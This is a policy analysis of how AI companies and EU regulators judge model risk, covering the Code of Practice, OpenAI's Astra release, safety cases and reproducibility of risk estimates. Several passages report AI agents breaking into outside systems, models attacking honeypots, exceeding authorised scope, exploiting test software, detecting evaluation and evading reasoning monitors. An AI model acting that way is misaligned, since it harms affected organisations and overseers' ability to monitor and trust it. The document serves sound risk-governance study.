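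A safety margin has to cover the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the assessment missed something, or that people get around the safeguards. Suppose the model completes 4 of 10 attempts. With a margin of 15 percentage points, the company would treat its success rate as 55% and the tier as reached, but with a margin of 5 points, it would treat the rate as 45% and the tier as not reached. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

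The company may "only proceed" if it finds the risks acceptable, both individually and together. It has to explain its own method for judging the overall risk. If the risks are too high, or the company can foresee that they soon will be, it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

Afterwards the company sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI companies. The report must justify the decision, explain who influenced it, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, and generally at least every six months for its most capable models. CSET notes that companies need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only in limited circumstances.

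The most important choice the Code leaves to the company is how much risk to accept. CSET sees an advantage in making the company choose early, because it can't then adjust its tolerance to suit a model it is about to release. But a company may revise its framework as long as it records what it changed and why. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its own rules just as its Astra model approached the highest cyber level in them. The AI Office will see the list of changes and has to judge whether a company made them because it learned from an accident or because the old rules had become inconvenient.

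### What the Commission can enforce

The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Regulators assume that companies following the Code comply with the Act, while other companies have to show compliance in their own way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, but Meta has not.

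The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can now demand technical documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A company that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In serious cases, the office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU.

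These powers work best against a company that skipped a step or can't explain a decision. They are harder to use against a company that completed every step but chose a generous risk limit, because the Code gives no figure for acceptable risk. The office also has few people to check companies' reasoning. Its evaluation unit has a staff of 36, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

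The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risks got extra questions about their safety duties. On November 6, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' systems.

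Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). This is a problem for the whole procedure, because a company can't correct its risk model using a near miss it hasn't noticed.

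The new questions cover the number of incidents, their effects in Europe, and how the companies changed their risk assessments afterwards. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, Uuk (2026) adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three research and advocacy groups ask the EU to go further if necessary, by evaluating models, fining companies, and removing models from the market. The groups also want the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

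It is unclear whether the law covers these incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act doesn't apply, while a Commission official argued that it can if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. As of mid-October, the Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty. If the exemption applies, the Code's signatories have promised more than the Act requires, because the Code's rule on acceptable risk covers decisions to develop a model as well as decisions to sell it.

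### How three companies decide

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. One at the Critical level also needs them during development, because it could do harm inside the company or escape from it. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

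So the level depends only on the model's ability. OpenAI's decision to release the model then depends on whether it believes the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but no numerical threshold defines "sufficiently".

In the 2025 version of its Frontier AI Framework, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, describes threat scenarios that could produce them, and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of those scenarios. Meta says it will stop developing such a model if it can't reduce the risk. This is closer to scenario analysis than OpenAI's levels are, but the word "uniquely" makes the test very hard to meet. Criminals already extort small firms without AI, so a model that more than tripled the losses wouldn't uniquely enable the crime. If a rival's model offered the same help, neither model would meet the test. The framework has a lower level for models that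 give significant help without making the attack possible, and the result in those cases depends on what Meta counts as significant.

Anthropic relies on risk reports under version 3 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026. In these reports, the company describes what its models can do, how people could use them to cause harm and which safeguards are in place, then assesses the overall risk. It also keeps capability thresholds, including two for chemical and biological weapons. In a risk report, the company can account for a weak safeguard or a new kind of attacker, which it can't do with a capability threshold. But an overall assessment in words gives the company more discretion in interpreting the evidence.

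Suppose each of the three companies had a model that tripled ransomware losses, and that criminals could get similar help elsewhere. OpenAI would ask how capable the model is and whether its safeguards are strong enough. Under Meta's strictest test, the existence of the other models would count in favour of release. Anthropic would have to explain in its report why the remaining risk was acceptable. None of the three would have to compare $43 million with a dollar limit.

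### The decision to release GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's decision about Astra is the best documented of 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It delayed parts of the model's development. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it released the model with restrictions.

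The evidence for the Critical designation was about the model's capabilities. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the score may be inflated. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws that had become public after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

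In a further test, specialists gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering any ideas. The model found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The specialists then discovered that this copy lacked some of the browser's normal protections, so Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also broke the protections of an operating system within 12 hours.

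The testing company Irregular got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's first condition for Critical refers to "many" hardened systems, so a strict reader could argue that a browser and an operating system aren't enough. OpenAI took the more cautious view. That seems right for a designation that triggers safeguards, because a missed danger could do far more harm than the time and money wasted on a false alarm.

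OpenAI decided to release Astra on a different basis, its judgement that the safeguards were sufficient. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two ways the model could cause severe harm: criminals could misuse it, or it could take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. These are incomplete scenarios, and OpenAI did not estimate how probable they were or how much damage they would do.

Some of the numbers it published could go into a causal model. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests in a set of tests designed to get past its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried 20 different approaches, and each had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would work is:

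1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 83%

The real chance of getting harmful help should be lower than in OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI also runs separate filters and watches for suspicious accounts. But it may be higher for a criminal who is better than OpenAI's testers at getting the model to comply. To estimate the remaining risk, an analyst would need to know how often the filters miss requests that the model fails to refuse.

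OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions with "honeypots", which tempt a model to attack the systems around it when its assigned task is too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. In a note added on September 9, the company acknowledged that passing every test doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings, partly because models may detect that they are being tested.

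Some evidence also weighed against relying on one of the main safeguards, OpenAI's use of other AI systems to monitor Astra's written reasoning and stop suspicious activity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, and it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. A model that hid a harmful aim might pass the honeypot tests and escape the monitors for the same reason, so both safeguards could fail together.

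The access restrictions reduce the risk of misuse. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Other customers got a version that refuses such work.

Readers can't repeat the most important tests because OpenAI withheld the names of the products, their settings and the details of the attacks. It had a good reason, since the products' makers might not yet have fixed the flaws. More importantly, readers don't know how much remaining risk OpenAI would have considered too much. If they did, they could at least argue about whether Astra's risk was below that limit.

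### Two more decisions of 2026

OpenAI had planned to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later confirmed that the company had held the model back, and cited the decision as an example of needing more time to meet its safety standards.

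The reported reason was the model's behaviour, with no mention of greater ability. A policy based only on capability would have treated the model much like its predecessor. The company judged that the behaviour fell short of a standard, but outsiders don't know how often the model exceeded its authority or what rate would have been acceptable. Companies usually publish detailed test results when they release a model, so the public learns least about the models they reject. This makes it hard to work out where a company draws the line.

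Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. It found that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new kinds. Both findings are about what the model can do, not how likely an attack is. A few convincing successes can show that a model has reached a threshold, but to show that it hasn't, testers need reason to believe that nobody could have got more out of the model than they did.

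Setting a threshold takes a lot of judgement, as OpenAI's tests of Astra's biological abilities show. In one test, the model had to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. OpenAI set what it calls an indicative threshold of 9.40 with the help of a statistical comparison, internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. A different group of experts might have put it elsewhere. Lower scores are better in this test, so Astra's score of 13.13 fell short of the threshold.

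OpenAI also retired an older biology test after finding that some intermediate versions of Astra could work out from a variable name in the test software how many correct answers each question had. Astra scored 0% on the test, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 30%. A stronger model scoring lower than its predecessor is another reason to doubt that the test measures ability well. A reader who learns only that Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2 can't tell how close it came, or whether a similar flaw affected the result. Publishing the full test might help someone build a weapon, so outside evaluators with private access can check this better than the public can.

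### Safety cases and risk models

By November 2026, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, or from employee use to public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

A risk model produces an estimate of harm, which may turn out to be high or low. A safety case starts with the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the author has to support it. For the ransomware example, the main claim could be that offering the model through a chat service will add no more than $20 million a year to small firms' losses. The company would divide this into smaller claims:

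1. The scenarios it studied account for most of the possible harm.
2. With the safeguards in place, those scenarios add no more than $15 million a year.
3. The safeguards work about as well against real criminals as they did in tests.
4. The company will notice and respond in time if one of these claims turns out to be false.

Each claim needs evidence. The second claim comes straight from a risk model. The model also shows which parts of the argument matter most. For example, if the estimate depends heavily on how often criminals get past the filters, the third claim deserves more scrutiny than the rest.

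Information flows the other way as well. The company's tests for the third claim provide a failure rate for the risk model. If a reviewer objects that criminals could use a trusted customer's stolen account, the analysts can add this route to their causal model. Similarly, Mylius's analysis of a published safety case sketch found unsafe commands, such as a late shutdown, that a full safety case would have to deal with.

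An estimate inside a safety case also has to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose a company argues that a disaster has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening in a year. A reviewer is 90% confident in the argument and thinks that, if it is mistaken, the chance is one in 100. The overall probability is:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109

The total probability is about one in 900, eleven times the company's estimate of one in 10,000, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken. Refining the company's estimate would barely change the total, but having a second team look for errors in the reasoning could change it a lot.

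Supporters of basing decisions on safety cases point out that the company has to show that its system is safe, so a regulator can refuse permission without proving that the system is dangerous. A safety case can also use evidence that is hard to turn into a probability, such as a computer's lack of an internet connection. It applies to a particular use, so a good argument for a chat service doesn't carry over to downloadable weights, because the company can't monitor how people use them.

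The main danger of a safety case is that the people writing it set out to show that the system is safe, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. A long, well-organised document can then persuade readers who don't have time to check it. It is also hard to judge total risk from separate safety cases. Five companies could each argue convincingly that their own model is safe enough, while the five models together did more harm than society would accept.

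A risk model handles that problem better, because analysts can combine the estimates and compare the result with a common limit. They can also use the model to estimate how much a safeguard reduces the risk. But when most of the inputs are guesses, the final number can make the decision look more scientific than it is, and a company can bring it below the limit with a few optimistic inputs.

The Code requires scenarios, risk modelling and a risk estimate. It also requires a "detailed justification" of the decision, along with the conditions that would undermine it, which is close to a safety case. This combination makes sense as long as someone independent tries to find flaws in the justification. For cybercrime, where there are records of past losses, the decision can rest largely on the estimate. For loss of control there is no such record, so a regulator would learn more by asking what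 has to be true for the system to be safe, and how the company knows it is true.

### Deciding when the estimate is very uncertain

If the analysts can't tell whether a system's risk is above or below the limit, the person in charge can use the average estimate, use an upper bound, or refuse to accept the system until more is known.

Whether the upper bound is the more cautious choice depends on how the uncertainty is distributed. Suppose a regulator allows a system to add $40 million of harm a year, and analysts describe two systems. The first will probably add $10 million a year, but there is a 20% chance that criminals will find it far more useful than expected and that it will add $115 million. The second will almost certainly add $10 million, but there is a 2% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would lead to $10 billion of harm a year.

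| System | Average estimate | 95% upper bound | Decision on the average | Decision on the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of $115 million | $31 million | $115 million | Accept | Reject |
| 2% chance of $10 billion | $210 million | $10 million | Reject | Accept |

A 95% upper bound leaves out anything with a probability below 5%, however terrible. The average includes rare disasters, but only if the analysts thought of them and gave them sensible probabilities. A regulator worried about catastrophes could use the average together with a much stricter bound, such as 99.9%, although a handful of tests is too few to estimate that bound well.

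Combining upper bounds can also make an estimate far more cautious than intended. In the ransomware example, the three steps of an attack succeed 42%, 50% and 60% of the time. Suppose the 95% upper bounds for these rates are 55%, 65% and 75%. Using all three bounds in the model raises the estimated losses from $43 million to $92 million a year. But if the errors are independent, all three true rates would reach their bounds only about once in 8,000 cases. Analysts should instead calculate a single upper bound for the total loss. Estimates under the Code can become too cautious in the same way if a company adds separate margins for the model's abilities, the quality of the tests and the strength of the safeguards. However, large margins in several places may be justified if the errors have a common cause, such as a new way of getting past every filter.

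Waiting makes sense when the company can learn something that would change the decision. Take the first system in the table. Suppose it will be useful for one year, its benefits are worth $45 million over that year, and the company can count them against the harm. Releasing it now has an expected net benefit of $45 million − $31 million = $14 million. Alternatively, the company could spend three months finding out how useful the system really is to criminals. If the added harm turns out to be $10 million a year, which has an 80% chance, the company releases it for the remaining nine months. Otherwise it holds the system back. The expected net benefit is:

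0.8 × 0.75 × ($45 million − $10 million) = $21 million

Waiting is better, even though the company loses three months of benefits. If the study took six months, the two choices would be equally good. If it took three months but couldn't distinguish between the two possibilities, the company would still have to decide based on the average, and the expected benefit would fall to $10.5 million.

The second system is harder because a study would have to find a flaw that has only a 2% chance of existing, and a few months of clean tests may be only weak evidence that the flaw is absent. "Not until more is known" can then become a ban that nobody decided on, so a regulator who gives that answer should specify what evidence would be enough. The Code already requires companies to list the conditions under which a decision to proceed would no longer hold. A company that holds a model back could similarly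 publish which results would allow its release.

OpenAI's decisions about Astra combined these approaches. In August it acted on an upper bound, adding protections because it couldn't rule out the Critical level. It also waited, holding back a large training run until August 28, when new security requirements were in place. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident had made stronger safeguards more urgent. When OpenAI released the model, it relied on its own judgement of the remaining risk, and readers can't tell whether that judgement was closer to an average or to an upper bound.

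Releasing a system in stages is often better than waiting, because the company can learn while few people have access. But the lessons depend on who those people are. Trusted testers may discover that a model ignores instructions or deletes files, but they will reveal little about what the ransomware group would do with the model, because the group isn't among them.

Whether the company can reverse a release also matters. It can shut down a chat service if losses rise, but it can't recall downloaded weights, so discovering a problem after release is much less useful. The case for a strict bound or a longer wait is therefore stronger for downloadable models, even when the estimated harm is the same.

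The Code refers to the precautionary principle, particularly for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully. From this it concludes only that companies should consider current trends in AI development and adoption when they identify risks. It doesn't tell them to hold back every model whose risk is uncertain. It also doesn't specify whether they should base the decision on the average or an upper bound of the estimated risk, so even a company that follows the procedure exactly has to choose between them.

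## Whether different teams reach the same result

Suppose a company and a regulator both follow the Code's procedure for the AI system in the ransomware example. The company finds the risk acceptable, and the regulator finds it too high. One of them may have made a mistake, or both may have worked carefully from different assumptions. An outsider can't tell which without knowing where the two analyses differ.

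### Three kinds of reproducibility

People who ask whether a risk estimate is reproducible may have any of three demands in mind.

| Demand | What stays the same | What changes | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team repeats its own result | Everything | The date | Chance, or choices that nobody wrote down |
| Another team repeats it from the same inputs | Scenario, causal model, data and estimates | The people | Unclear instructions, or an error |
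| Developers and regulators reach the same verdict with their own inputs | The AI system | Potentially everything else | A difference in any input, or in the limit |

A team can easily repeat the arithmetic. SaferAI's method uses random draws, so the total varies slightly from run to run, but this variation shrinks with more draws. Expert judgement is harder to repeat, because experts who answer the same question a month later may remember their first answers.

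Repeating a result from the same inputs helps check the calculation, but it can't reveal a bad input. If a worksheet has the wrong number of criminal groups, everyone who uses it will get the same wrong total.

Developers and regulators can reach the same decision without agreeing on how much harm a system would add. If the limit is $20 million a year in added harm, estimates of $25 million and $60 million both lead to rejection. But estimates of $19 million and $21 million lead to opposite decisions, even though they differ by only $2 million.

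### Where two analyses diverge

In the ransomware example, the first team found that the system adds $31 million a year, which is over the $20 million limit. Each row of the next table changes one choice and keeps the others the same. The figures are again invented.

| Choice | What the second team does | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Counts only the ransoms, which are 60% of the losses | Adds $19 million | Accept |
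| Structure | Includes stolen passwords, which work 20% of the time, as an alternative to deceiving an employee | Adds $38 million | Reject |
| Data | Uses a survey in which the average loss is half as large | Adds $16 million | Accept |
| Estimators | Asks experts who expect no new groups and no extra attempts | Adds $16 million | Accept |
| Baseline | Compares the system with the previous model, when losses were already $36 million | Adds $7 million | Accept |
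| Limit | Caps total losses at $50 million | $43 million in total | Accept |

Five of the six changes reverse the verdict, and a competent analyst could defend any of them. Differences can also cancel out. A team that included stolen passwords and used a survey with 17% lower losses would get $31 million again. Anyone who compared only the totals would think the two analyses agreed.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

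Some of the best evidence on how much competent teams differ comes from the chemical industry. From 1998 to 2001, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia store in the ASSURANCE project. They came from research institutes, a consultancy, a university and the British safety regulator. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results.

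The store had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places for ships and trucks to load and unload. The teams got the same documents, visited the site once, and shared the answers to their questions. Each team looked for hazards in its own way, then estimated how often accidents would happen and how far the gas would spread. Each team analysed its own scenarios and a common set of 11. The coordinators then traced why the results differed and asked the teams to recalculate the frequencies with some inputs fixed.

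The teams used very different methods, and their lists of hazards differed a lot in detail, but all of them found the most important accidents. They agreed less on how frequent the accidents would be. Six teams estimated the frequencies, and the table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for four of the accidents.

| Accident | Ratio at first | Ratio with some inputs fixed |
|---|---|---|
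| A 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| A ship's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 1,400 | 615 |
| A truck's unloading arm breaks or comes loose | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| A truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about the pipe came from different assumptions about its length and hours of use. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one team assumed the pipe was used for 20 hours a year while others assumed it was always in use. When every team used 10 metres and 8,000 hours a year, the ratio fell to six.

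In the last row, the differences grew after the coordinators fixed the number of truck visits, with one team's estimate for a burst tank rising more than 600-fold. Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as mostly a factor of 10 to 100, with the truck's unloading arm as the exception. This understates the differences, since their own figures for the ship's arm and the truck's tank are also well outside that range.

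The estimates for the truck's unloading arm stayed far apart because of one team. It divided the accident into four causes: a broken arm, a truck that moves while still connected, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Published failure data existed only for a broken arm, so the team guessed the other three, and its guesses made up most of the total. Without that team, the ratio would have been 40.

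The teams agreed much more closely on the order of the accidents. In the first round, all six teams that estimated frequencies put a burst truck tank among the least likely, and four put the ship's unloading arm among the most likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent things had to go wrong, and it put the burst truck tank among the most likely accidents. Its method ignored how strong each barrier was, so one very reliable barrier counted for less than two poor ones.

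Estimates of the consequences differed too, partly because the teams were describing different events. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped into the air at once. Others assumed that the concrete wall around the tank would hold the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof would break. For a ruptured ship's tank, estimates differed because of a gap in scientific knowledge about how much of the ammonia would evaporate from the water. The teams' figures ranged from 8% to 60%. In unfavourable weather, the estimated distance at which the gas could still kill 1% of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

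Despite all this, the teams that calculated the risk to the surrounding population all found that the plant exceeded the Dutch limit, which allows accidents that kill ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years. At that frequency, their estimates of the death toll ranged from 20 to 2,000. Agreement was easy in this case because the project had invented a much denser population than the real plant had around it. The teams' results would be less consistent for a planner deciding how far from the plant to allow houses. For a burst pressurised tank, one team's figures would support a zone of 570 metres and another's a zone of 3,800 metres.

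Lauridsen and colleagues attribute much of the spread to "operational uncertainty", meaning the judgements, habits, deadlines and access to data that shape an analyst's work. They rate the definition of the scenario as the most important factor. They also cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between the teams. One team's confidence interval may therefore be a poor guide to what a second team would find.

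The chemical teams' estimates differed by factors of hundreds, even though the teams had drawings of the plant and decades of records on pipes and tanks. AI analysts face some of the same problems and have less of this kind of information.

### How closely the experts agreed

In SaferAI's cyber study, nine human experts estimated the same ransomware scenario using the same causal model and baseline. This removed most of the sources of disagreement in the ammonia exercise, and the remaining disagreement came mainly from the experts themselves.

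Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts were less sure of themselves when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation, across that expert's answers, between the width of the expert's range and the distance of the best guess from the group's average. The correlation would be 1 if the expert's ranges always got wider as the guesses moved further from the group, and about 0 if there were no connection.

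The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. Some experts allowed for the chance that their colleagues knew better, while others were about as confident when no one agreed with them as when everyone did. A low correlation doesn't prove an expert wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group might be far from the truth, in which case a confident outlier could be the only one who is right.

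Two experts' answers look like mistakes. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it. The other gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability. A second team given only the group's combined figures would reproduce the total exactly and would not notice either case.

Estimators can agree closely on parts of a risk estimate and still disagree on the total, as the comparison between SaferAI's LLM estimators and human experts shows. The LLM estimators' probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total harm sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

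Multiplication explains how this can happen. If two of the quantities are 70% lower and everything else is equal, the total is:

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

That is 91% lower, or an elevenfold difference. The human experts also thought extreme losses more likely, which raised their average further.

The LLM estimators agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues suspect that the five professional profiles they gave to one language model were too similar to produce a real range of opinion. The estimators also sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could do a harder task, which makes no sense because the instructions specified that such a system could also do all the easier tasks.

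### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Nobody knows the true values in SaferAI's ransomware model, so neither group's estimates can be checked against them. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) therefore tested LLM panels on questions with known answers. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber report.

Researchers used published scores from the cybersecurity benchmarks BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, in which AI agents try to demonstrate 1,507 flaws in open-source software. Each time, they hid one score and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the rest. Panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other scores would have missed by 12 to 20 points. The panels' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98.

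Memory doesn't seem to explain this, because the errors were about three to four times as large when Lorenz and Fritz asked the two models to state Cybench scores without any supporting information. But the panels depended heavily on being told which AI agents they were judging. With all names and descriptions removed, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two.

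This is good evidence that LLM panels can estimate a missing score from similar scores. It is weaker evidence about crime, because there are no records of how often gangs succeeded with slightly worse AI. The panels' uncertainty estimates were also poor, as their ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then gave LLM panels questions that human experts had already answered. In an earlier study led by Murray, two human panels had estimated how likely criminals with AI help would be to develop a piece of malware, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's answers were only 5 points away from those of one human panel. This doesn't show that GPT-5.1 was accurate, because its answers must have been far from the other panel's, and nobody knows which panel was right.

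A question from SaferAI's ransomware study shows how a panel can agree on a mistake. The experts' worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. It then asked for the average ransom in a way that could mean either of two things: the average among firms that pay, which is $550,000, or the average over all successful attacks:

0.30 × $550,000 = $165,000

The question was meant to be about firms that pay, and the human experts read it that way. In each LLM panel, four of the five simulated experts started from $165,000. The fifth member of the Opus panel read the question correctly and estimated $575,000. After seeing a summary of the other answers, it decided its estimate was too high and lowered it to $275,000, so the panel came closer to agreement because its one correct member moved towards the error. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question,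 every simulated expert's estimate for the least capable AI system was within 6% of $550,000 before any discussion.

Panels can give the same reasons and still produce very different estimates. For the most capable AI system, both LLM panels wrote that the police, a crowded market and the limits of criminal organisations would hold down the number of ransomware groups. From a baseline of 10 groups, GPT-5.1's panel estimated 27 and Opus 4.1's estimated 175, while the human experts estimated 30. For attempts per group, GPT-5.1's panel estimated 310 and Opus 4.1's estimated 900. Together, the Opus 4.1 panel's two estimates imply almost 19 times as many attempted attacks as the GPT-5.1 panel's.

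The general problem is that estimators can share an error. Suppose expert *i* gives the estimate:

estimateᵢ = truth + b + eᵢ

Here *b* is an error that all the experts share, such as a misread question or the same outdated report, and *eᵢ* is the expert's own error. Comparing the experts reveals only the differences between their own errors, because *b* is the same for everyone. If *n* experts' own errors are independent, with an average of zero and a typical size of σ, the typical error of the group's average is:

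√(b² + σ²/n)

If experts share an error of 20 percentage points and each also has an individual error of 6, one expert is typically off by about 21 points, and the average of nine is still off by about 20. Yet their answers are so close together that the group appears accurate to within a few points.

Disagreement between teams is more informative than agreement. If two careful teams estimate the same quantity at $10 million and $100 million, at least one of them is badly wrong. Two estimates of $10 million could both be right, but they could also match because both teams used the same bad survey.

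### What separates companies from regulators

A company and a regulator are unlikely to start with the same information. The company has its own test results and may have records of how people misuse its service. The regulator may know more about criminal groups. Murray and colleagues lacked much of the data they wanted, and suggest using a privileged dataset, like the one from Google's threat intelligence group in the study by Rodriguez and colleagues. A company that owns such data could follow SaferAI's method exactly and get a baseline that neither a regulator nor a smaller competitor could check.

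Some of the secrecy is justified, as when OpenAI withheld the details of Astra's attacks. Secrecy was also a problem in the ammonia exercise, though a milder one. The plant's owners insisted on anonymity, and the seven full analyses remain unpublished, partly because they refer to confidential documents. Outsiders can see how much the teams' results differed, but they can't rerun any of the analyses.

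Confusion also arises because people interpret the same terms differently. The chemical engineers disagreed about what "catastrophic" and "likely" meant, even though they shared a profession and were discussing the same plant. AI companies leave terms such as "meaningful uplift" undefined and often use a different baseline from the one a regulator might choose.

Gaps in company policies also make this hard to fix from outside. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised one such gap, a severe harm with no stated probability. If a company states neither a probability nor a limit, a regulator can't reproduce its verdict, because part of the reasoning was never written down.

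The company also benefits from a low estimate, and the range of defensible values is wide. If an analyst could reasonably halve each of the four main quantities in the ransomware model, the total would fall by a factor of 16. Regulators can favour higher estimates, since the public is more likely to blame them for a disaster they allowed than for a useful product they delayed. None of the seven chemical teams was trying to get a licence for the plant, so estimates probably differ more than theirs did when one side has money at stake.

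Differences between teams would remain even under a common legal rule. France based its planning around chemical plants on how far the harm from an accident could reach, while the Netherlands also considered how likely the accident was. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that the choice of team could affect the result more than the choice between these approaches.

### What could bring results closer together

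Shared reference scenarios are the best-supported way to reduce disagreement between teams. In the ammonia exercise, agreeing on the length and use of one pipe removed nearly all of a 20,000-fold disagreement. For AI, companies and regulators could agree on a written ransomware scenario that specifies the attackers, their access to the AI system, the victims, the period and the unit of harm.

The exercise also shows that a reference scenario can leave out information that some methods need. The coordinators took the common scenarios from the team that counted barriers. That team did not need to specify how much pipe was at risk, so the descriptions omitted it, and the teams that estimated frequencies had to guess. People who use different methods should test a reference scenario for AI before anyone relies on it.

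Publishing a worksheet takes little effort, and it lets others find flaws in the questions as well as repeat the arithmetic. Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguous ransom question because they had the experts' worksheet, individual answers and written reasons. They found few other studies that published this much. LLM panels also make it practical to test a worksheet before human experts see it. A traditional study with several rounds takes three to four months, while Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's ransomware questions with GPT-5.1 in about 11 minutes, for $11 in fees. If simulated experts read a worksheet in two different ways, it may well confuse human experts too.

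Common taxonomies, such as the public lists SaferAI used, help teams notice when they are discussing different things. But a shared label can also hide a disagreement, as "catastrophic rupture" did. Two teams could both estimate the harm from "ransomware against small firms" when only one of them counts lost trade. Each category therefore needs a definition that includes what to count.

Outside audits, which Illinois lawmakers included in SB 315, could meet any of the three demands, depending on what the auditor does. An auditor who recalculates the company's worksheet checks whether another team can repeat the result from the same inputs. This will catch a misplaced decimal point but not a survey chosen because it suits the company. To learn whether the verdict would stay the same with different inputs, the auditor has to choose some inputs independently, and should write them down before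 seeing the company's figures to avoid anchoring on them.

The auditor would also need access to the private test results. The main advantage of an audit over publication is that an auditor can examine a dangerous capability under a confidentiality agreement and tell the public only whether the company's conclusion holds. The public then has to trust the auditor, who may depend on the company for future work. A regulator could test auditors by planting false numbers in an analysis and seeing whether the auditors object.

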